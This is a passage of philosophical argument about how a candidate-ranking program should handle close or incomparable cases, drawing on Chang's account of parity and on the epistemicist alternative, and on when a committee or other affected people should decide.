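Much of the design does not need parity. Suppose hard cases are vague instead, so that each weight from 0.35 to 0.65 is one acceptable way of making "better candidate" precise. The program would flag the same pairs. If the committee chose a weight above 0.5, it would also make sense for it to rank C above D, since it should keep using the phrase in the sense it has settled on. But the choice of weight would be a stipulation, and on Chang's account of vagueness, the members could make it by tossing a coin.

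If the candidates are incomparable, a flag is still useful because it stops the program from inventing a ranking. The last step is then harder to justify, because plumping for A over B gives the committee no reason to favour C over D unless it also adopts a policy of putting productivity first. *Parity versus Ignorance* defends the epistemicist view that people are irresolvably ignorant of how the options compare. On that view, the flag would indicate ignorance, and asking the committee would not reveal the right answer, since its members cannot know it either.

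On any of these views, an employer, a patient or an electorate may still be entitled to decide what matters, and a program that flags close cases would show them where they have a decision to make. But without will-based reasons, Chang's argument that a person must actually commit no longer holds. A machine could then act on a good prediction, as long as the people concerned had agreed to this and could overrule it.
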